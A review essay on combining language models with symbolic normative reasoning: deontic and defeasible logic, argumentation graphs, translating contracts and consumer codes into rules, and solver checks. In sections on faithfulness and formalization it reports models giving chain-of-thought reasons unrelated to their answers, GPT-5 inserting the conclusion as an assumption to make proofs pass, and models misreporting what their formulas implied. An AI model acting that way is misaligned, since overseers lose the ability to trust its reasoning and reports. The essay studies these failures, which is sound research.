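# Symbolic normative reasoning as a scaffold and check for machine-learned outputs

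## What a symbolic layer adds to a neural system

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can respond to a question in almost any wording with fluent prose, but its construction doesn't guarantee that the response follows from a given set of rules. Older reasoning programs instead apply fixed procedures to explicit formulas, rules or arguments. Anyone can inspect these procedures, but the programs can't use an ordinary English sentence until somebody has rewritten it in their notation. A growing body of research combines the two approaches, and the part of a combined system that works on explicit rules is called its symbolic layer. This layer can serve as a scaffold, which structures how the system reaches an answer, or carry out a validation, which tests a finished answer against stated rules or reasons.

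Many of these rules are norms, which state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only under certain conditions. For example, a tenant must give a month's notice, and a doctor may not disclose a patient's record unless the patient agrees. Norms conflict, have exceptions and leave much unspecified, so people who rely on an answer about them usually also want to see the reasons for it.

### How a fluent answer fails

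In *SoK*, a review of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that an automated fact-checker typically returns a label without recording which document decided it or what would have changed it. Without that record, a confident mistake reads just like a correct answer.

Moral questions rarely have a known correct answer, but an unstable verdict is still a warning sign. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, keeping each story's moral conflict intact. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts of four models from 2024 and 2025. That is hardly more than noise, since the same models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of the stories when given the unchanged text three times.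 Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts.

An answer may also fail to follow from the reasons offered for it. Suppose a contract allows the recipient of confidential information to use it solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes *stated in the agreement*, though many readers would think so, because nothing in the clause guarantees that the agreement states the purpose. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on cases like this one, taken from real non-disclosure agreements. Under the simplest prompt, which asked for a direct answer, the models said that a conclusion followed when the contract left it open on 12% to 30% of all test items, depending on the model. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025)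 found that even the best models it tested were inconsistent on a simpler step, inferring that someone may do a thing from the fact that they must do it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of 13 models justified their choices in moral dilemmas by universal principles while choosing actions that fit a more conventional outlook. That evidence is weaker, because it relies on another language model to sort the responses into stages of moral development.

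The third failure, which is harder to see, is that a model may give reasons that had little to do with how it reached the answer. Current models usually write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in plain language, before they answer. This explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with pairs of opposite questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the example printed in the paper, its chain of thought correctly compares the hemispheres. When asked the reverse question, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. The printed chain of thought for that question does not compare the hemispheres and instead claims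 that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain of thought looks passable alone, but together they suggest a bias towards No that neither mentions.

The full test covered 4,834 such pairs and 15 leading models, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two wordings and the errors followed the model's general leaning on that type of question. The rate ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They take seriously the possibility that a reworded question leads the model to recall different facts and reason faithfully from them to a different answer. Recall cannot explain a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. In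 about half the pairs, only the cited facts changed, so those cases are less clear. The method compares outputs and does not examine the network's internal workings. It also needs questions with a definite answer, which makes it hard to apply to moral and legal judgement, where good arguments may support different conclusions.

Most chains of thought in that test passed, and the models tested are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulty in monitoring the reasoning of their latest systems.

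*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an explanation by whether it helps predict what would change the answer. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 runs. Renaming the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to one run in 30. It took this experiment to show that the misleading names had been causing the mistake. A symbolic layer that computes a verdict from written premises makes such experiments easy, because one can change a premise, run the procedure again, and see whether the verdict changes.

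### Norms, exceptions and arguments

Logicians write norms in deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission to ordinary logic. A formula can then state that an agent ought to do something without implying that the agent does it. Exceptions can make the formalism break down, even in situations that most people handle without much thought. For example, two rules in their simplest form might be that whoever has promised to attend a meeting attends it, and that whoever finds an injured person stays to help. If someone who has promised to attend finds an injured person and cannot be in both places, the rules and the facts contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

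People handle it because they treat both rules as defeasible. A defeasible rule normally holds but gives way to an exception or a stronger rule. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koons defines such reasoning as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid", meaning that the premises support the conclusion but further information may defeat it. W. D. Ross's prima facie duty is a similar idea in moral philosophy. Such a duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it. *William David Ross* (2010), in the same encyclopedia, calls this the most innovative element of his theory.

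One way to compute with defeasible rules is to treat each application of a rule as an argument and record which arguments attack which. The result is an argumentation framework, a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges are attacks. Anna's morning can serve as an example.

Anna has promised to attend a meeting at ten. People ought normally to keep their promises, so she ought to go. No other argument attacks this one, so the system accepts its conclusion.

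On the way, Anna comes across an injured cyclist on an empty road. He needs help and only she can give it, so she ought to stay. This argument from the injury attacks the argument from the promise. Since nothing attacks the argument from the injury, it is accepted and the argument from the promise is rejected. The conclusion is now that Anna ought to stay.

Then an ambulance crew arrives and takes over, so the cyclist no longer needs Anna. This new argument attacks the argument from the injury, and nothing attacks the new argument, so the argument from the injury fails. That was the only objection to keeping the promise, so the argument from the promise holds again, and Anna ought to go to her meeting, though she will be late.

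The procedure behind this is mechanical: it accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. (Attacks that run in a circle need a more careful definition.) In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Here, the news of the injury removed one, and the news of the ambulance restored it by removing Anna's reason to stay, without giving her a new reason to attend. The graph shows which effect each piece of news had.

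Arguments can also support each other. If Anna's colleagues cannot decide anything without figures that only she has, that strengthens the argument from the promise. Some systems give every argument a numerical strength and combine attacks and supports by a formula. The argumentative language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) work this way.

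When rules are written as logical formulas, a program called a solver determines whether a conclusion follows from them, often by looking for a counterexample. Let P stand for the premises and H for the conclusion. If no assignment of meanings and truth values makes "P and not H" true, then H follows from P. If none makes "P and H" true, then P contradicts H. In all other cases the premises leave the matter open. Wang and colleagues used exactly these definitions for their contracts, with a widely used solver called Z3. For the clause about confidential information, "P and not H" can be true, because the parties might never have written the purpose into the agreement. A solver given a correct translation therefore returns "undecided" where a fluent reader says yes.

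### The pipeline and the layer's three roles

Most systems of this kind use what *DeonticBench* (2026) describes as a two-stage pipeline, in which a language model translates a text into a symbolic program and an external solver runs it. The best-known early examples, Faithful Chain-of-Thought and Logic-LM, date from 2023. The full pipeline also turns the solver's result back into language. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls the three steps formalizing the question, deciding it and narrating the result. In Anna's case, a model would turn her message from the roadside into facts (a promise, an injured person, nobody else present) and rules. The symbolic layer would then compute which obligation stands, and a model would write the reply. The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes designs like this,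 in which one component passes its output to the other, from systems that merge learning and argumentation into a single model and from those in which one component approximates the other.

What matters more than the plumbing is who has the last word. A symbolic layer can decide, check or advise.

When the symbolic layer makes the decision, the language model supplies the inputs and a fixed procedure computes the verdict. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) sketches a medical case. The system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a certain condition and the drug treats that condition well. A physician then adds an argument that this patient has a contraindication. The new argument attacks the second premise, the solver recomputes the whole graph, and the recommendation may change. The result doesn't depend on how a language model responds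 to the objection. This property, called contestability, means that a person can change a stated reason and the output will respond predictably.

When the symbolic layer serves as a check, the model produces its output as usual, and fixed tests then accept or reject it. A second language model could do the reviewing instead. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared the two options on argument graphs that language models extract from text. The reviewing model found nearly all the structural defects, such as arguments that support each other in a circle. But it also objected to almost one in ten correct graphs, sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs, and took far longer than the equivalent exact test. There is therefore little reason to use a language model to find defects that a short program can define exactly. This conclusion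 does not extend to judging whether an argument is good, which no short program can define.

When the symbolic layer advises, it passes formulas or arguments back to the language model, which makes the decision. This can score higher than letting a solver decide. Wang and colleagues had five language models translate contracts into formulas, then gave each model's formulas to both a solver and the model itself. All five models judged more accurately than the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83.0% against the solver's 74.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.2% against 45.3%. With formulas from DeepSeek and Llama 3.1, the solver scored below the 48% that answering "undecided" every time would achieve.

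The solver scored lower even though the researchers had relabelled the contracts by its own strict standard, because it had only the formulas to work from. Where the translation had dropped an assumption, the solver returned "undecided" or worse, while the model could draw on background knowledge of contracts. All five models also reported results as though they had worked through the formulas, when running the formulas gave something else. Their higher score therefore came with a weaker link between the displayed logic and the answer. In this comparison, the advising role was better for getting the most correct labels, but it is close to useless for someone who has to defend each label by pointing to the formulas.

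### Four questions about one answer

Phrases such as "formally verified" or "logically grounded" conflate several properties that a system can have or lack separately: correct translation, valid inference, the right norms, and results that a person can understand.

A solver checks only whether an inference is valid. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) show in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that a valid proof may rest on an unfaithful formalization. They had two models translate 303 logic problems and prove the answers in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. When a model did both jobs in one pass, they found no sign of systematic cheating. When they fixed the translation first and asked for the proof afterwards, they found by comparing the two stages that GPT-5 had added assumptions in 107 cases over three runs. More than half of these assumptions were the conclusion to be proved.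 DeepSeek-R1 more often mistranslated a premise at the start, and the checks missed the error because everything afterwards was consistent with it. In Anna's case, the equivalent would be a translation that records the ambulance as having arrived when her message said it was on its way. The inference from that translation would be valid but would leave the cyclist alone.

The norms themselves can be wrong. If the rule base ranks any promise above any rescue, then even with a perfect translation and a perfect solver, the system will conclude that Anna should keep her promise and pass the cyclist without helping. No solver can detect this mistake, because the conclusion follows from the rules. But an explicit rule base lets people read the rule and object to it, which they cannot do with a neural network's billions of numerical weights.

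Whether anybody actually reads it depends on the last question. Readers can understand a graph with three arguments unaided, but a proof with several hundred steps may be open to inspection and still mean nothing to the person whose benefit claim it decides. There is little evidence on this point. Rago and colleagues call the lack of user studies a crucial gap in work that combines argumentation with machine learning, and Vasileiou and colleagues note that even the format of an explanation affects how well patients and physicians understand it and how much they trust it. Errors can also enter when a language model reports the result in words. Huang and Deng observe that the solver's guarantee covers the formula but not this step, so a sound verdict can still reach the reader as a false statement.

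### From hand-built rules to "Reasonable Machines"

Computational argumentation is more than three decades old. For most of that time, as Vasileiou and colleagues recount, the need for structured inputs limited its practical use. Experts had to write the knowledge base and rules of each domain by hand, and the finished system could not read a letter or a news report. Learned systems removed that obstacle but created another, the absence of explicit rules. Delphi, a 2021 neural model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, would give a verdict on almost any everyday situation typed into it, with no such rule behind the verdict.

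By then, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), a computer scientist and a legal scholar in Berlin, had already proposed combining the two. *Reasonable Machines*, their short manifesto, which reports no experiments, called for "ethico-legal governors" around opaque AI systems. Regulating bodies would define legal and ethical theories, and experts would encode them in formal logic. Whenever the opaque system proposed an action, the governor would search those theories for a justification, check the action for compliance, and control whether it went ahead. The neural network would supply fast intuition and the symbolic layer slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "System 1" and "System 2".

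Benzmüller and Lomfeld's most debatable claim is that the governor's reasons can justify the network's proposal even though they may have nothing to do with how the network arrived at it. They argue that people are in the same position. Much moral psychology holds that we act on intuition and find our reasons afterwards, and society still functions because people can check whether an action and the reasons given for it meet shared standards. On this view, transparency about the network's inner workings is unnecessary. They would even allow a second neural network to produce the reasons, as long as the reasons comply coherently with the standards.

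This view has some merit, since a court reviewing an official's decision often cares more about whether the law supports it than about what the official was thinking. But a justification found afterwards doesn't resolve the problem of unfaithful chains of thought. It can show that an action was permissible, but not why the system chose it over other permissible actions. Nor does it help predict what the system will do in the next case, which is the test that Karvonen and colleagues apply. The gap narrows if the governor can veto actions, because an action then goes ahead only when a justification exists, which makes the justification at least part of why it happened. A governor that merely attaches reasons to whatever the network does would add very little, since a large enough body of norms will contain some argument for almost anything.

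## Translating ordinary language into rules and facts

A symbolic layer reasons only about the formulas it receives, so even flawless reasoning won't correct a mistake in translation. Consumer codes are full of sentences like "A supplier must not close a complaint unless the customer agrees." Before a program can apply this sentence, a person or a model has to recognise it as a norm, choose names for what it mentions, write out the prohibition with its exception, and decide for each complaint whether the facts fit the names.

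### One sentence in four steps

The norm is easy to spot here because "must not" signals a prohibition. Other sentences are harder to classify. "A review may take ten days" contains "may" but does not give permission. "Complaints stay open until the customer signs" has no modal verb, yet it is probably just as binding on the supplier. Long documents also have to be split into passages before translation. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, translated part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code and had trouble choosing a passage length, because long passages risked losing details and very short ones made it harder to reuse names from one passage to the next.

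The vocabulary for this sentence needs only three names, complaint(X), consent(X) and close(X), where X stands for any complaint. Logicians call these names atoms. The choice of atoms determines what the system can tell apart. If consent(X) covers both a signed form and a customer's silence after three reminders, no later rule can treat the two differently.

Next come the conditions and the exception. Horner and colleagues write norms in defeasible deontic logic, where the arrow means "normally", [F] means forbidden and [P] means permitted. The sentence becomes two rules:

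```
r1: complaint(X)              ⇒ [F] close(X)
r2: complaint(X), consent(X)  ⇒ [P] close(X)
```

A third item ranks r2 above r1. Without the ranking, the rules block each other whenever the customer agrees, because neither can defeat the other.

There are at least two other ways to write "unless", and they differ slightly in meaning. A translator could fold the exception into the condition, so that the rule forbids closing a complaint when the customer has *not* consented. The program then needs proof of non-consent before it forbids anything, so a supplier that never asked is free to close the complaint. Another option is to add a rule that switches r1 off when the customer consents. This lifts the prohibition without granting a permission. The distinction matters if the code also forbids closing a complaint while a billing dispute is open, because an explicit permission would conflict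 with that second prohibition, whereas switching off r1 does not affect it.

English also leaves open whether the customer's agreement is the only exception. In the Australian code, the clause behind this example also lets the supplier close a complaint after complying with any of three other clauses. A translator who reads "unless" as "if and only if not" would add a permission or a prohibition that the drafters didn't write.

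Finally, a real complaint arrives in which the customer has written "Fine, do what you like." Someone has to decide whether this counts as consent(X). The rules can't settle that question, because they take its answer as an input.

### What experts can and cannot supply

The 1986 logic program of the British Nationality Act is a well-known early example of a rule base written by experts. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder usually codes four or five pages a day, with serious concerns about burnout.

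Experts also disagree about how to translate the same text, which is the more awkward problem. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. They agreed on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules, even when differently worded items with the same meaning counted as matches. After they settled on a common vocabulary and tried again, agreement on terms rose to 85%, but agreement on rules reached only 26% to 53%.

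Researchers usually grade a machine's translation against one expert's version, so in any score below, a rule that doesn't match may be a mistake or a second defensible reading. Horner and colleagues argue that a true gold standard may not exist, because only a court can give the authentic interpretation, and only for provisions that somebody has litigated.

### Documents translated by a language model

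Horner and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 snippets from the code's section on complaints. Their best prompt included three worked examples and told the model to define the atoms, lay out the if-then structure, identify what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and then write the rules.

They judged the output with six questions. The first is whether the rules cover everything in the snippet. The other five, applied to each rule, are whether it is well formed, whether it means the right thing, whether the obligation, permission or prohibition is correct, whether the conditions are right, and whether the names are clear and consistent. A rule earns a fifth of a point for each of these five it passes, until its first failure. The snippet's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the rules leave anything out.

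Halving the score is a lenient penalty. For the clause on closing complaints, one output consisted of four permissions (the customer consents, or the supplier has complied with one of the three other clauses) and left out the prohibition. A program running these rules would never flag closing a complaint as a violation, yet the output would earn half marks if each permission were perfect. A stricter version of the score counts only perfect snippets.

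Comparing the models' output with the expert translation, which contains 52 rules, gives firmer numbers. With the best prompt, o3 produced 57 rules. Of these, 44 had the same conclusion as an expert rule, but only 36 (69% of the expert's total) also had the same conditions. GPT-4o, after one round of extra training on 44 snippets from other sections, also matched 36 but produced only 45 rules, so fewer were surplus. Further rounds of training made it worse. An older system based on hand-written grammar rules had matched 24 of 36 expert rules, or 67%, but the expert's rules were counted differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The language models were not much more accurate than the older system. Their advantage is that the older system needed many iterations and depended on the exact format of the text.

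The models assigned the correct deontic operator to every obligation, permission and prohibition, but they made mistakes with conditions and names. They joined alternatives with "and" where the code has "or", or added unnecessary conditions to a rule. They also gave the same thing different names in different snippets. The expert used one atom for a complaint that the supplier can resolve in 15 days, while the models used several near-synonyms, which a program treats as unrelated. The newer reasoning models were especially prone to this, producing up to 96 atoms compared with the expert's 69. Listing the earlier names in the prompt increased reuse, but the models then used old names where they didn't belong.

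The models handled cross-references worst. For the three other clauses that allow a supplier to close a complaint, they created sensible atoms meaning "the supplier has complied with this clause". But they didn't use these atoms when they translated the clauses themselves, so nothing in the rule set could make the atoms true, and the permissions, though well formed, could never apply.

Some mismatches were not errors. The code requires suppliers to explain their priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The expert translation omits this requirement, so some models lost marks for including it.

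*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) addresses the vocabulary problem. The system extracted 443 rules from 81 pages (1,663 sentences) of policies and procedures at a university, the Asian Institute of Technology. A small open model, Mistral 7B, labels each sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or none of these, with short examples of each label in the prompt. It then writes a logical formula, guided by three demonstrations. A fixed template, with no language model involved, turns the formula into a constraint in SHACL, a web standard for checking data stored as a graph. At this stage, the system must choose names from a registry of the institution's own terms.

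On 15 rules from the EU's data protection regulation, the names matched the official vocabulary exactly in one case without the registry and in 11 with it. In a separate run, retrieving the ten most similar official terms for each rule and showing them to the model gave nine matches, so most of the benefit comes from just showing the model the right words.

One annotator labelled the sentences by hand, and two more checked a sample of 50, with high agreement. Mistral chose the right label for 86.9% of the rules, but it was less accurate on permissions. It recognised 290 of 308 obligations but only 49 of 75 permissions, and it labelled 22 of the rest as obligations. It failed to write a usable formula for 92 rules, mostly because the sentences were long, compound or full of bullet points. For those rules, the system translated the English directly into SHACL instead.

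To test meaning as well as labels, Kaewsawee and colleagues ran 69 of the constraints on data that should pass or fail, and got an F1 of 0.866. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. The test was not independent, because the same project had built the reference set, the vocabulary and the constraints.

PolicyKG has a more basic limitation with the complaint sentence. Its template would turn the prohibition into a constraint that allows no closed complaints, and the exception into a second constraint with a note that it overrides the first. The system does not reason with that note, which Kaewsawee and colleagues intend for a later defeasible layer. Until someone builds that layer, the checker would report a supplier for closing a complaint even with the customer's agreement.

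### Rules learnt from past cases

Sometimes the useful rules aren't written down, but there are decided cases to learn them from. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues pair a neural network that reads case descriptions with ABALearn, a program that learns rules and exceptions from examples. ABALearn uses assumption-based argumentation, in which a rule may rest on an assumption and an opposing argument attacks it by proving the contrary of that assumption.

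Suppose ABALearn has to learn the complaint rule from two past cases. In the first, the supplier closed a complaint without the customer's consent and the regulator found a breach. In the second, the supplier closed one with consent and the regulator found none. ABALearn starts by memorising that the first case is a breach. It then replaces the particular case with its features, which gives the general rule that closing a complaint is a breach. That rule wrongly covers the second case, so the program adds an assumption, roughly "nothing unusual applies". It memorises the second case as one where the assumption fails, and generalises this to a rule that the assumption fails when the customer consented. The program has now learned that closing a complaint is a breach unless the customer consented, without anyone writing the exception by hand.

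In the real system, Vasileiadis and colleagues get the features from Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. BERT is a neural network from 2018 that turns a passage into numbers from which simple classifiers can predict labels. One of their two datasets concerns tort law, the law of liability for damage. It describes each case by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone suffered damage and whether the act caused it, and the program must predict whether there is a duty to repair the damage. The other dataset concerns eligibility for a welfare benefit and includes numbers such as age and distance to a hospital. They trained the reader on 3,000 cases and gave ABALearn another 1,000.

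The results depended heavily on how accurately the system extracted features from the text. Without fine-tuning, Legal-BERT extracted the tort features with an average F1 of 0.66, and the F1 for the final outcome was 0.59. Fine-tuning raised these scores by 22.8% and 33% respectively, and using a separate network for each feature added a few per cent more. The complete system beat classifiers built on BERT and Legal-BERT without fine-tuning, with a 39.5% improvement over Legal-BERT on the welfare data. It did not beat the same networks when they were fine-tuned to predict the outcome directly. ABALearn did far better when given the true features instead of extracted ones, and with enough examples it matched or slightly exceeded a decision tree, a standard method for learning readable rules.

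The datasets contained only features and outcomes, so a language model wrote the case descriptions from them. Extracting the ten features from a judge's account of a real dispute would be harder, because the model wrote its descriptions to express those features.

The learnt rules are open to inspection, but they can be hard to follow. Some have eight conditions, and the system had numbered at least 29 exceptions. Noise in the extracted features made this worse, because ABALearn added workarounds to fit it. In the short excerpt that Vasileiadis and colleagues use to explain the method, a person who has breached a statutory duty must repair the damage *unless* the act caused it. Tort law normally requires causation for liability, so a lawyer who reads the rule can see at once that it is backwards. The procedure requires learnt rules to fit the examples, but not to make legal sense.

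The three sources of rules fail in different ways. Experts are slow and disagree, language models write plausible rules that don't connect to each other, and learning from cases produces rules that match past decisions for reasons no lawyer would accept. Learning also needs many decided cases with consistent features, so it can't be used for a new statute.

### When the facts are missing or in conflict

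Another difficulty in mapping a case onto the vocabulary is that often nobody knows whether an atom is true. The file may contain nothing about the customer's view, or it may contain both a call note recording that she agreed and an email in which she refuses.

With only true and false available, a system has to assign one of them both to a customer who refused and to a customer whom nobody asked. A third value, "unknown", separates the two cases. A fourth, "conflicting", records evidence on both sides without letting the contradiction spread to unrelated questions, as it would in classical logic. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) uses these four values in MONIR, a format between the text of a technical standard and the program that checks compliance. MONIR stores two separate marks for every fact, one for evidence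 in favour and one for evidence against, and the four combinations of these marks are the four values.

Norms do not receive truth values in MONIR. A rule either issues an obligation or prohibition or it doesn't, and a further rule can exempt someone from it. Suppose one rule forbids closing a complaint, another exempts the supplier when the customer consents, and the supplier has closed the complaint. With the reporting policy that Yang and colleagues supply, their definitions give these results:

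| Evidence about consent | State of the exemption | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Only in favour | Applies | Compliant |
| Only against | Does not apply | Noncompliant |
| None | Pending | Noncompliant and undetermined |
| On both sides | Contested, but still lifts the prohibition | Conflicted |

The third row is useful to a supplier because it shows that producing evidence of consent would change the result. The last row is more debatable, since disputed consent is enough to remove the violation and leaves only a warning that the evidence conflicts. A regulator might well prefer the violation to stand. Whoever writes the exemption can arrange this by requiring both evidence of consent and no evidence against it, but they have to notice that there is a choice.

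Yang and colleagues prove that once the evidence is fixed, the time a computer needs to work out the result grows only moderately with the number of rules. It is much harder to determine whether *some* way of filling the gaps would put the supplier in breach, because each unknown fact doubles the number of possibilities. Their paper is purely theoretical, with no documents translated and no language models tested. They provide a place to record missing and conflicting evidence but don't measure how well a model would fill it in.

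Some evidence suggests that language models working alone often answer yes or no when the rules leave a question undecided. In *LLM-COGNICA*, Koumi and Kakas (2026) describe a system in which a language model translates a decision policy into a restricted English of IF, ONLY IF and UNLESS sentences, and an argumentation program then applies it. They wrote 80 scenarios in which a condition was unknown or two equally strong rules conflicted. Their program answered "maybe" every time. OpenAI's o3-mini, given the same translated rules, answered "maybe" in 40% of cases, and in 41% when allowed more reasoning. In the rest it answered yes or no. o3-mini is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

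### Leaving the engine in charge

If a model's translations are useful but unreliable, one sensible response is to let it only propose rules. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool built this way. Users explore a dispute, such as a well-known American lawsuit over who owned a baseball, and can add facts and rules in plain English.

Suppose the user types the exception about consent. The language model must return a structured proposal that gives the premises and conclusion as identifiers, the type and strength of the rule, and a plain description of any new identifier. Fixed checks then reject proposals that are malformed, have missing or duplicate identifiers, refer to rules that don't exist, or contain impossible combinations. The model receives the error and may try again, up to a total of three attempts. If a proposal passes, a second call to a language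 model looks for mismatches between the request and the formula, but its comments are only advice. The user then sees the rule in formal notation and as an English sentence, and can refine, cancel or apply it.

The argumentation engine recomputes which conclusions stand only after that, just as it would for a rule typed by hand. The English version comes from templates and a glossary, so the user reads a rendering of the formula itself. If a language model wrote that sentence, it might hide the error the user is looking for. The glossary is the weak spot, because the model drafts the entries for new identifiers. If it invents "the customer agrees" when the scenario already contains "the customer consents", the sentence looks correct but the rule doesn't connect to anything. The model is instructed to reuse identifiers, but Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may differ on this.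 The tool highlights every conclusion that changes, so an alert user may notice that a supposedly important exception has changed none.

Bowers and colleagues admit a language model to the hosted service only if it passes every case in a test suite, in every repetition. The cases cover questions and rule-writing in all six built-in scenarios. Quotations must appear word for word in the source documents, any status the model reports for a conclusion must agree with the engine, and each proposed edit must match the expected operation. Requiring success every time is a much better standard than a high average, given how erratic models can be. But they publish no scores for individual models, so readers can't tell how the models compare or how many failed. The test of edits may also check only that the model added a rule when asked to add one, in which case a rule with a wrong premise could pass.

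### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

The main objection to all these systems is that a formula can be syntactically valid and still misstate the text. A single word can cause this. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 everyday statements that express no obligation, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the statements without these words and 98% with them. Llama 3.1 70B went from 1% to 86%. "Must" had the strongest effect and "have to" the weakest.

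The keywords also shift people's judgments, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, human ratings of obligation rose from 1.90 to 3.33 when the keywords were added, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. "You must take an umbrella" is grammatically deontic even if nobody has a duty to carry one, so a linguist might agree with the models' ratings. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday statements, with or without the keywords. Several other models still showed the bias.

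The reverse error, missing a duty that is stated without such keywords, gets less attention but matters just as much for finding rules in a document. On a second set of sentences that do describe duties, GPT-4o recognised only 6% when the keywords were absent. A translator that relies on "must" will treat some friendly advice as norms and miss norms that a drafter stated as plain fact.

This helps to explain two seemingly contradictory results. In the telecommunications code, "must" nearly always imposes a duty, and the models that Horner and colleagues tested made no errors with deontic labels. When Kaewsawee and colleagues tried their classifier on 200 clauses from leases, its F1 for permissions fell to 0.038. Leases grant permissions with phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the classifier treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. A perfect score on one kind of document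 is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another. Kaewsawee and colleagues expect a new registry to fix the problem, but their registry is used only at the last stage, after the classifier has mislabelled the clause. The classifier would need its own list of phrases, which they haven't tested.

Better prompting reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Park and colleagues gave the models two examples of real obligations and two of harmless sentences containing the keywords, and asked for reasons. Averaged over six models, the share of harmless sentences misclassified as obligations fell from 88% to 28%, while the models still recognised 95% of the real obligations.

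Several checks can catch errors that prompting does not prevent. Suppose a translator has made one of three mistakes with the complaint sentence: writing that the supplier *must* close the complaint when the customer agrees, leaving out the prohibition, or using two different names for consent.

A syntax check misses all three mistakes. It finds errors such as a rule that includes its own conclusion among its conditions, which Horner and colleagues saw in early outputs. A fixed vocabulary with only one term for consent can catch the third mistake, but not the other two, because every name in them is correct.

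Comparing the overall meaning of a policy and its translation by computer is a poor way to find translation errors. Koumi and Kakas had o3-mini translate 550 policies, all written by language models, then reviewed every translation by hand and had to correct 203 of them (37%). They also computed a similarity score between each policy and its translation. About 35% to 40% of translations needed correction whether their scores were high, middling or low. "Must close" and "may close" are very similar by such a measure, although the first states an obligation and the second a permission.

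A symbolic layer can also check its own rules for conflicts. In one of Koumi and Kakas's examples, an agent must always accept requests from department managers and always return requests that lack approval. The program detects that these rules conflict when a manager's request lacks approval, and prompts the developer to resolve the conflict. In the complaint example, the same analysis would detect a conflict between "must not close" and "must close" if nobody had ranked the rules. It would not detect that the prohibition was missing altogether, because the remaining rules would be consistent.

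The published translation of the same policy on requests contains a similarly easy-to-miss error. The policy begins "All requests should be made via the helpdesk", which is translated as "IF the request is via the helpdesk THEN accept request". The original is about where people should send requests, but the translation makes using the helpdesk a reason to accept them.

Human review is the obvious remedy, and the restricted English makes it feasible for people who don't know logic. Koumi and Kakas found that longer policies needed correction more often. Explicit exceptions caused relatively little trouble, so the complaint sentence, which uses a plain "unless", is one of the easier cases. The worst errors were about the strength of a rule when no single word marked it and the reader had to infer it from several sentences. Among policies that combined ordinary conditions with strong "always"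 conditions, 91% needed correction. A reviewer who checks one sentence at a time is likely to miss errors about rule strength too.

Test cases with known answers catch the most translation errors. Three are enough here: a complaint closed without consent should produce a breach, one closed with consent should not, and one left open despite consent should not. A translation that omits the prohibition fails the first test, and one that turns the permission into a duty fails the third. A translation that uses two names for consent fails the second, provided the test's facts come from the same translation step as real cases and not from a programmer who knows which name the rule expects. Comparing what follows from several models' translations of the same text can suggest further tests. All of these tests still depend on somebody's reading of the clause. If two lawyers disagree about whether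 a customer's silence counts as consent, the expected answer will reflect the reading of whichever lawyer wrote the test.

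## Deciding what follows when norms conflict

Even after a perfect translation, a program needs a logic to draw conclusions from the rules and facts. Classical logic, with its if-then arrow, handles norms badly, even though it is the obvious candidate.

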